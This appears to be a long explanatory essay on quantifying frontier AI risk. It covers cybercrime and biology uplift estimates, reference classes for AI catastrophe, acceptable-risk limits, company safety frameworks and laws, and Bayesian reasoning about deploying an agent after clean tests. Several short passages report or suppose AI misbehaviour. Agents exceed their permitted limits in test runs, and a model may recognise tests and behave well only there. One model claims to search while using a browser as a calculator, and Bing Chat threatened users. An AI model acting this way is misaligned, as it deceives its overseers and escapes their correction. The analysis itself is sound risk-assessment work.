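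In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models available in late 2025 raised the expected harm. In the other two, large-company ransomware and government espionage, they appeared to lower it. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other was that rare, very expensive attacks can account for most of the average. If an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $100 million 1 time in 10, the average is nearly $11 million. An estimator who gives a narrow range around $1 million unintentionally leaves out most of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

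Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated that releasing a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the public would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided it among ten kinds of attack. They then assumed how much more often attackers would try and succeed with such a model. Because the result scales with the starting figure, that interval alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion.

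Even the low end is far above $1 billion, which the team uses as a benchmark because California's frontier AI law treats that much damage from a single incident as catastrophic. But the yearly total consists mostly of small frauds (about 73% comes from phishing and other common crimes), so exceeding $1 billion doesn't mean that a billion-dollar attack is likely. The team also assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defence offset three-quarters of those common crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

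The team set most of the other inputs by judgement and did not carry their uncertainty through to the total. One of the better-grounded inputs comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 out of 10 attempts, and even that success rate has a 95% interval from 26% to 88%. The team's model supports the broad conclusion that unrestricted release could do substantial damage better than it supports precise estimates. For example, Anterola and colleagues calculate that restricted access would have to cut attackers' effective use to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. That target changes with every assumption, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that existing controls achieve it.

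Shared causes also matter on the attacker's side. An attack with four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 6% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if one underlying skill decides all four. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by asking how likely each step is to succeed once the previous one has. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume independence, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Measuring the dependence between every pair of factors soon becomes impractical, since ten factors have 45 pairs.

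The totals also can't be checked against past accidents, as an insurer checks a flood model against past floods, because AI has not yet caused the catastrophes being modelled. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, suggest comparing several models built on different assumptions. Two models' damage estimates might differ tenfold while both show that one safeguard prevents more damage than another. That is enough to decide which safeguard to build first, but not whether the remaining risk is tolerable. For that, a regulator needs an upper limit on the risk, and workshop participants worried that models covering only selected scenarios give something closer to a lower limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people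 prompt it and what tools they connect.

### What a biology trial adds

There is even less data on biological misuse. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes dividing an attack into four stages (research, procurement, building and deployment) and simulating the expected casualties per incident. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their own method to biology but did not produce an estimate because the evidence was too limited. Tests of AI models mostly measure knowledge, but several stages of an attack depend on hands-on skill.

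Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly measured how AI models affect novices' hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a set of standard tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models without their safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

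Nine successes are too few to show much about AI's effect. The ratio between the groups is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

The team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift of 1.4 times for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Some other results also suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the team chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned comparison.

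Imagine putting this uplift into a risk model. Used once, it makes the high estimate 3.5 times the low one. If a modeller applied it to three stages and took each end of the interval every time, the results would run from

$$0.74^3 \approx 0.4 \quad\text{to}\quad 2.62^3 \approx 18,$$

a 44-fold range. The direct comparison of people who had to complete all three core tasks gave a much narrower one. Where researchers can safely measure several stages together, they avoid some of the error that comes from multiplying separate guesses.

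The trial was also a rare test of expert judgement, on which all these risk models depend. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. These forecasts were too high by a factor of nearly two for the internet group and about five for the AI group. The uplift they imply, 2.25, is still inside the trial's interval, so the experts may have been right about the effect of AI but wrong about how hard the work was, and a risk model needs accurate estimates of both.

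These results don't set an upper limit on the danger. The participants were novices using models from mid-2025, 40% of them never showed the AI a picture of their work, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. People with more experience or newer models might benefit more. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

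### Which past cases are comparable?

Misuse models start from crimes that people already commit, but there is no agreed starting point for the largest fear, that an AI system itself causes a catastrophe. People use a reference class instead, and three are common.

Treating AI as new software means starting from a long record of faults that developers found and corrected. Even the worst accidents involving software, such as the two 737 MAX crashes, killed hundreds of people, not millions. This reference class has plenty of data, and today's AI models are literally software. The objection is that ordinary programs do not look for ways around their controls. If that ability is what makes AI dangerous, the record of spreadsheets and payroll systems is of little use for estimating the danger.

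A second class is powerful new technologies, such as electricity, aircraft and nuclear energy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread gradually enough for institutions to adapt and keep control. Societies have adapted to every major technology so far, which supports this view but is much weaker evidence that the rate of catastrophe is low. If there have been 100 such technologies and none has ended civilisation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the probability that the next one will. Even that bound may be too low, because nobody would be left to record a failure. It also depends on how many harmless inventions, such as refrigerators, one includes alongside dangerous ones, such as nuclear weapons.

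Others compare AI to the arrival of a more capable agent. The usual example is the effect of humans on other animals, such as chimpanzees, which now survive largely where people let them. On this view, what matters is whether the system can out-plan everyone who might want to stop it, regardless of how it was made. However, there are few such cases, and they differ from AI because chimpanzees did not design humans, test them or choose which ones to keep. Some animals, such as dogs, have also done well alongside people. The comparison can show that losing control to a more capable agent is possible, but it gives no usable rate.

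*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) relies less on past cases than on a theory of how training gives AI systems aims that nobody intended. Barrett and colleagues, who wrote the trial safety case for a coding agent, also tried their method on the book's argument. They concluded that when uncertainty is this high, the evidence may have to be structural and theoretical rather than direct measurements of a system. A critic then has to challenge the steps of the theory, because there is no failure count to dispute.

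One can also divide one's confidence among the classes. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million if AI behaves like software, 1 in 1,000 if it behaves like other powerful technologies, and 1 in 10 if it behaves like a more capable agent. With confidence of 60%, 30% and 10% in the three comparisons, the overall chance is

$$0.6 \times 10^{-6} + 0.3 \times 10^{-3} + 0.1 \times 10^{-1} \approx 1.03\%.$$

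The last class accounts for 97% of the total. If its weight is cut from 10% to 1% and the difference moved to software, the total falls to about 0.13%. Better data on software faults would hardly change either figure, which probably helps explain why forecasters' estimates for AI catastrophe differ so much.

Evidence can still shift the weights if the reference classes predict different things. If AI failures resemble ordinary bugs, corrections should make them rarer, and they should be no more purposeful in more capable models. If the agent comparison is right, more capable models should get better at working around restrictions that block a goal. The ten test runs in which AISI recorded unsanctioned actions partly fit the second pattern, because agents exceeded their limits while pursuing a task. They also fit the first, because some followed from faulty instructions and all took place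 with filters switched off. Repeating the same test on successive models, with the instructions corrected and the filters on, would separate the two explanations better than further argument by analogy.

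## Who sets the acceptable risk and who must prove it is met

Even if such tests led everyone to agree that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, somebody would still have to set the acceptable risk by deciding whether that was low enough. Since such estimates are usually missing or disputed, somebody also has to assign the burden of proof by deciding what happens in the meantime.

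American law assigns the burden of proof differently for medicines and dietary supplements. A company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under a 1994 law, the FDA must show that a supplement is unsafe before taking it off the market. Ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight, stayed on sale for years while reports of strokes and heart attacks accumulated, until the FDA banned it in 2004. Gaps in the evidence counted in the sellers' favour, even though nobody had decided that people who took ephedra should accept a higher risk.

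### Starr's two numbers for nuclear power

*Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) proposed an upper limit on risk and a much stricter target for designers. The limit was 1 death per 10,000 people per year, which Starr compared to the risks of everyday life. The target was 1 death per 100 million people per year, about one-hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. For a town of 50,000 people beside a reactor, the limit would allow five deaths a year, and the target one death in 2,000 years.

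Starr wanted the gap because engineers can only estimate a plant's risk by analysing its design, and their estimate may be wrong. A plant designed to the target would stay within the limit even if its true risk were 10,000 times the estimate. That margin is large enough to cover the error made by NASA's managers, who underestimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle by a factor of roughly 1,500. Starr also proposed compensating people who live near a plant with benefits, funded as an operating cost of the plant, because they bear most of the risk.

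Khlaaf and West use an example about disability to explain part of why Starr left the choice of limit to society. Many people think it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. The number of days lost is the same in both cases, and no measurement can show whether their view is right.

Limits on deaths have the same problem. In a country of 10 million people, a risk of 1 in a million per person per year could mean ten separate deaths every year, or everyone dying at once, on average once in a million years. Starr's limit treats these as equal. Dutch planners long used a second guideline for chemical plants, under which an accident that killed 100 people had to be 100 times rarer than one that killed ten. A limit for AI would need a similar guideline, since much of the concern is about harming many people at once.

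Starr, a technologist who had founded the American electricity industry's research institute, proposed a limit, but the decision belonged to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1986, after public consultation, the NRC adopted its own safety goals. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death, or about 1 in 2 million per year. This goal was 200 times stricter than Starr's limit and 50 times looser than his target.

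### What a capability threshold leaves open

Starr's limit applies to the risk that people face. A capability threshold triggers safeguards but does not set how much risk may remain once they are in place. To relate the threshold to the limit, a developer needs a model of how the harm would happen.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government will accept a certain kind of attack once in 1,000 years. A hundred people a year try to carry one out, and 1 in 100 would succeed with the help of an unprotected model. If the safeguards fail to stop a share $s$ of these people, then

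$$100 \times 0.01 \times s \le 0.001 \text{ per year}, \quad\text{so}\quad s \le 0.001.$$

The safeguards have to stop 999 attackers out of 1,000, however often each one tries. Critics could dispute the number of attackers or their chance of success, but they would know what the safeguards were meant to achieve. If nobody sets a limit, the developer chooses the safeguards and whatever risk remains becomes the accepted risk.

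Ziosi and colleagues write that in risk management, an organisation usually decides how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable during planning, before it analyses any risks. Deciding afterwards makes it tempting to accept whatever the analysis finds.

### How 12 company frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI checked how far companies had put such decisions in writing in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them, and each of these four areas has equal weight. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them.

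Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting practices that at least one company already used.

The scores for setting a risk tolerance were especially low. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while nearly all the others were below 10%. Meta lists outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from online fraud. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none for losing control of a model. These statements describe how bad an outcome would be, but a tolerance also needs a probability, which none of the 12 companies gave. None of them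 documented how it had chosen its tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside advice or public input.

Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Whatever its reasons, xAI was free to remove the thresholds because nobody else had set them.

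The grades measure what companies promise in one document. A careful company that writes little would score badly, and a company that sets its threshold far too high could still score well. The ranking also depends on the criteria. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that the team graded. The finding about probabilities depends much less on the graders' judgement, because anyone can check the 12 documents for a number.

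### What the laws require

Governments could set the limit that companies have left out. Current rules mostly require documents:

| Rule | What the company must produce | Limit on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Risk management records, test results and technical documentation | None, but the company must define test thresholds |
| EU code of practice, for the most advanced general-purpose models | A justification that the remaining risk is acceptable, much like a safety case | None, but the company must define its own risk tiers |
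| California's SB 53 | A published framework, reports on new models and reports of serious incidents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework and reports of serious incidents | None |
| UN regulation on automated driving | A safety case and evidence of a safety management system | None, but the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver |

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable". The maker must also test the system against probabilistic thresholds that it chooses in advance. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who objects that makers also largely certify their own compliance.

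The EU's code for general-purpose models requires a company that signs it to tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed and what would make the justification fail. The company does not have to wait for approval before release, but the European Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The burden of proof is therefore divided, since the developer has to make its case first and the Commission has to act if it disagrees.

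California's law covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, but it sets no maximum probability for them. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. This may encourage developers to make vague commitments, such as to do something "as appropriate", because it is hard to show that they have violated them.

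New York's legislature went further in 2025, passing a bill that would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, the governor negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor can discover that a company isn't following its framework, but if the framework sets no limit on risk, the auditor has nothing to compare the remaining risk with.

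### Has any major jurisdiction set a number?

Levy and Perl claim that no major framework has specified acceptable risk in measurable terms. They considered the EU, China, the Council of Europe and US federal policy. The laws in the table support the claim for severe harm from general-purpose models. The claim is too broad for AI as a whole, because two of the jurisdictions they considered have counterexamples.

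TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, sets measurable limits on failure for generative AI services. A company must test its service on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. But these limits apply to test answers, many of them about politically forbidden content, and nobody has shown how a 10% failure rate on the test relates to harm in use.

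The other is the EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, which suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for American drivers in 2013. This is a limit on real harm from a system that usually depends on machine learning. The EU calls the figure indicative and lets manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at that speed, to support the figure statistically. Waymo's driverless cars had travelled just over a third of that distance by June 2026.

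Older risk limits still apply when a company puts AI into an aircraft or a reactor, but there is no accepted way to show that a neural network meets them.

Levy and Perl propose that regulators set the acceptable level of risk and engineers check whether a system meets it, which is the division of labour Starr wanted. A government could adopt this division without using Levy and Perl's statistical method, but for a chatbot it would first have to decide which failures to count.

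### The case against waiting for evidence

Some people think governments should know more before they regulate. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, he said rules should rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI compared with other computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

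Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing. Developers hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies may also avoid recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. If regulators act only on documented risks, companies have another reason not to document them.

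They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce information.

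Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine. Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI safety. California has since required some of the others.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The comparison shows that such calls can be insincere, but it does little to show that these ones are. By 1965 researchers had studied many smokers who had died of lung cancer, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. They also point out that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. That is a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but it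 doesn't refute it. The point about who holds the information is much stronger, because it applies even if everyone is sincere.

The two groups also agree more than their dispute suggests. Both support a registry and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani and his co-authors give regulators no particular role. Process rules alone would not satisfy a safety engineer, because a developer could register its model, report a serious risk and release the model anyway unless somebody had the power to stop the release.

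### The case against demanding proof of safety

Safety engineers would make the developer show that the risk is tolerable before release. One objection is that some things, such as a low death rate for driverless cars, can only be proved through use. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes by June 2026 than human drivers would have had. If regulators had required statistical proof before release, the people spared those crashes would have been injured during the delay.

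Another objection is that a developer of a general-purpose model can't prove it safe for uses that nobody has thought of yet. Requiring such proof would in effect ban these models. Large companies can also afford far more testing and paperwork than small ones, so a heavy burden of proof might leave the market to a few developers without making their models safer.

Engineers can answer the first objection by pointing out that they also accept other evidence, such as development records for aircraft software. The second is harder. A developer could limit the release to uses it has analysed, but the product would then lose much of its value.

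The burden can also depend on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that a model's risk is intolerable. If releasing such a model would cost $L$ and needlessly withholding a good one would cost $W$, release is the better choice when

$$p\,L < (1-p)\,W, \quad\text{so}\quad p < \frac{W}{W+L}.$$

If a wrong release is nine times as bad as a wrong delay, the developer needs to be 90% sure that the risk is tolerable. If it is 999 times as bad, the developer needs to be 99.9% sure. A writing assistant could therefore require much weaker evidence of safety than a model that can attack computer networks. Somebody still has to decide how bad each error is, and a developer that bears the losses from delays but not most of the harm from a wrong release will tend to choose a low value for $L$.

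Developers already treat gaps in the evidence differently. Cohere excludes some risks from its framework, including models that copy themselves, because it considers the research on them immature. OpenAI added protection by extending its monitoring of Astra because it was still unsure whether the model had reached the company's Critical threshold.

British workplace law offers a compromise between making employers prove that nothing can go wrong and making others prove that there is a danger. Its regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, normally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year to a member of the public as intolerable, the same figure as Starr's limit. Below that, an employer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If prosecuted for failing to do so, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

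A similar rule for AI would work even where nobody can estimate the total risk, because a regulator could ask why a company had left out a precaution that its competitors take. Casper and colleagues similarly suggest that courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers. The gap between the median framework score of 18% and the combined best of 54% suggests that many companies would have omissions to explain. However, the comparison won't reveal a precaution that every company neglects.

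### Could an industry body set the standard?

Developers' proposals in late 2026 address the burden of proof more fully than the limit on acceptable risk. OpenAI's September guidelines on training runs place that burden on the developer but set no public limit on risk. Anthropic's planned policy on the pace of development could add conditions for moving ahead, though Anthropic would set them for itself.

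A planned industry standards body could at least stop each company from writing its own rules. This has worked in aviation, where engineers from manufacturers, airlines and government agencies wrote the software standard DO-178C through RTCA, a private standards organisation. The FAA accepts the standard as a way to comply with its rules. The companies helped decide what counts as good evidence about software, but the FAA decides how rare a catastrophic failure must be and whether an aircraft may fly.

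American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects plants and compares their performance, and operators take it seriously partly because an accident at one plant can damage the whole industry. AI developers may have a similar interest in one another's safety. But the institute works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. In 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. An AI standards body could also criticise a developer, but California's law provides for fines and gives no official the power to stop a release.

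## How the same test results lead to opposite decisions

Besides the test results, a decision to deploy a system depends on a base rate, a view of how well the tests represent real use, an acceptable level of risk, and a default for when evidence is missing. Changing any one of these can reverse the decision, even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to carry out a million tasks a month. The agent has passed 3,000 tests without a harmful failure. To keep the calculation simple, assume its true failure rate is either 1 in 10,000, which would mean 100 harmful failures a month, or 1 in a million, which would mean one. Before seeing the results, Maya gives the higher rate a 50% chance and Tom gives it 1%.

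An agent with the higher rate passes all 3,000 tests with probability $0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.741$, and one with the lower rate passes them with probability $0.999999^{3000} \approx 0.997$. By Bayes' theorem, Maya's probability for the higher rate becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.741}{0.5 \times 0.741 + 0.5 \times 0.997} \approx 43\%,$$

and Tom's becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.741}{0.01 \times 0.741 + 0.99 \times 0.997} \approx 0.7\%.$$

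Maya therefore expects about $0.43 \times 100 + 0.57 \times 1 \approx 43$ failures a month, while Tom expects 1.7. If the company accepts an average of up to 10 a month, Maya would not deploy the agent, but Tom would.

The tests hardly changed either person's mind because a bad agent would pass them about three times in four. It would pass 30,000 tests only 5% of the time, so a clean result there is much more informative:

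| Clean tests | Maya: chance of the higher rate | Maya: failures expected per month | Tom: chance of the higher rate | Tom: failures expected per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50.5 | 1% | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 43% | 43 | 0.7% | 1.7 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 5.8 | 0.05% | 1.05 |

After 30,000 tests, both would deploy the agent, even though Maya still thinks the higher rate is nearly 100 times as likely as Tom does.

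### Where the starting base rate comes from

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a development method whose products have all met their reliability target so far. If nothing else is known, the chance that the next product meets it after $n$ successes in a row is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

By this formula, Maya's 50% suits someone who thinks no earlier system is comparable to the agent, and Tom's 1% suits someone who can list 98 comparable systems, all of them good. A colleague who listed ten such systems would start at about 8%, and after 3,000 clean tests she would expect 7 failures a month and agree with Tom. The tests can't show whose list is right, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

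The previous version of a model is an obvious source for a base rate, and some evidence suggests it can work well unless the model's behavior has changed substantially. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed past ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the replies to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. But 11 of the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for eight of those, the replayed conversations gave the closer estimate.

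*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many miles driverless cars must travel without a death to give an assessor 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The answer depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure, which uses no prior belief, is 275 million. A fleet that had driven that many miles without a death would satisfy the first assessor but not the second.

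More testing can reduce this kind of disagreement. Maya would accept the agent after about 23,300 clean tests. Even someone who started out 99.9% sure that the higher failure rate was correct would accept it after 93,000, only four times as many. But if both possible failure rates and the acceptable level were 1,000 times lower, Maya would need about 23 million.

### Whether the tests represent use

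So far Maya and Tom have both assumed that the tests resemble the agent's real work. Suppose instead that Maya sees a 1 in 5 chance that the tests can't reveal harmful failures at all, perhaps because the agent recognises them and behaves well. An agent with the higher failure rate would then pass 30,000 tests with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24,$$

instead of 0.05. Maya's probability for the higher rate would be 20% after those tests, and she would expect about 20 failures a month. More tests of the same kind would never bring her estimate below 18, so she would never deploy the agent.

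After 3 million clean tests, her probability for the higher rate would be back up to 45%. Even an agent with the lower rate should fail about three times in that many tests, so a perfect record suggests that the tests don't work. A single failure would be more reassuring than none, because it would show that the tests can detect failures, and working tests would have caught about 300 from an agent with the higher rate.

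Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found a similar effect when an assessor doubts that test runs are independent. If the assessor's initial confidence is too low, tests without failures eventually reduce it further. In some scenarios, a system that has failed a few times earns more confidence than one that has never failed.

The same difficulty arises when the environment changes. Suppose a driverless car has covered 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for the more confident assessor above, and the company wants to move to a second city. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 99% sure the car will be no more dangerous there needs another 19 million miles without a death in the new city. An assessor who is 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the first city required.

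Maya and Tom might both be right, if they work for different companies. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a model has no single failure rate, because people use it for different things. Suppose the agent fails on 1 payment in 1,000 and on nothing else. If payments make up 10% of the tasks at Maya's company and 0.1% at Tom's, the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 at Maya's and 1 in a million at Tom's. They could settle this disagreement by counting payments. They could also re-weight the existing test results to match each company's mix of tasks, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes, although this can't help with a kind of task that nobody tested.

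A developer can also make the tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Forecasts from replayed conversations were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough for many decisions.

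The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, the model would use a web browser as a calculator while claiming to search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With an error of that size, an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would appear to fail once in 210,000. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the method might miss that agent's failures entirely. The team traced most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools available to the model. Engineers can probably reduce those differences, but not by running more conversations through the same simulation.

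### What counts as acceptable

Even if Tom comes to agree with Maya that the agent has a 43% chance of the higher failure rate, they may still decide differently. If a failure takes an hour of somebody's work at Tom's company, he may accept 50 failures a month. If a failure at Maya's company sends money to the wrong supplier, she may accept only 10. Since they both expect 43 failures a month, Tom deploys the agent and Maya doesn't, and no further test can show whose limit is right.

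They may also need different degrees of confidence. Maya's 43 failures a month is an average of two possibilities, 100 and one, and a cautious manager may care more about the chance of 100 than about the average. If the company must be 99.9% sure of the lower rate, Tom's original 0.7% chance of the higher rate is too large, so he has to refuse just as Maya does, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 60.

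The acceptable failure rate changed during the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how the software in the reactor's main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the software on that basis, so the experts didn't have to settle their disagreement about the stricter figure. Later tests, designed to represent real operation, supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

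Bishop and colleagues say it was never clear how confident the Sizewell regulators needed to be. IEC 61508 doesn't specify how much confidence its safety integrity levels require either. After Sizewell, a British study group discussed requiring assessors to be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", alongside the existing rule on reducing risk, but by 2011 nobody had adopted the idea.

### What happens when evidence is missing

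Maya and Tom may also be unable to justify a precise starting figure. Suppose they agree only that the chance of the higher rate was between 1% and 50% before testing. After 3,000 clean tests, they should expect between 1.7 and 43 failures a month, and their company accepts 10. Tom would deploy the agent unless the evidence shows that it exceeds the limit, while Maya would wait until the evidence shows that it doesn't. They agree about the evidence and the limit but have different defaults. Where a law assigns the burden of proof, it determines which default applies.

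After 30,000 clean tests the range is 1.05 to 5.8, all of it below the limit, so both would deploy. Their defaults haven't changed, but they no longer affect this decision. If the tests left out payments, however, the range for payments would be as wide as before, and the decision would still depend on the default.

A default can also be hidden inside a calculation. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands but can't say anything about the other 1%. If the expert ignores that 1%, the estimate is 1 in 2,000. The most cautious assumption is that in the remaining cases the system fails every time, which gives

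$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{1}{2{,}000} \approx 0.0105,$$

or about 1 in 95. Here a little testing helps enormously, since after 50 clean demands even the most cautious estimate is about 1 in 1,750. This assumes that the test demands resemble real ones and that the checks catch every failure.

### Allowing for more than two failure rates

A real agent could fail once in 1,000 tasks, once in 50,000 or at any other rate, so a model with only two rates may seem too simple. The table shows what several people would expect if they allowed for more possibilities:

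| Belief before testing | Failures expected per month after 3,000 clean tests | After 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tom: 1% for 1 in 10,000, otherwise 1 in a million | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| Maya: 50% for each of the two rates | 43 | 5.8 |
| Every order of magnitude from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million is equally likely | 44 | 6.3 |
| 50% that the rate is at most 1 in a million, with the worst case assumed otherwise | 94 | 10.3 |
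| Every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 333 | 33 |

Someone who spreads their belief evenly over the orders of magnitude ends up very close to Maya, though this is partly a coincidence because the result depends on where the range stops. Someone who considers every rate equally likely is far more pessimistic, because they start with almost all their belief on rates above 1 in 10,000. Even after 30,000 clean tests, that person would refuse to deploy an agent that Maya and Tom would accept.

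Tests also change estimates differently when the failure rate could lie anywhere in a continuous range. Maya considers only two rates, so her estimate falls quickly once the tests can distinguish them, and then stays near one failure a month. When every rate is possible, clean tests rule out the high rates but leave slightly lower ones possible. Ten times as many clean tests then reduce the expected number of failures by a factor of about ten, but never prove that the agent is the good one.

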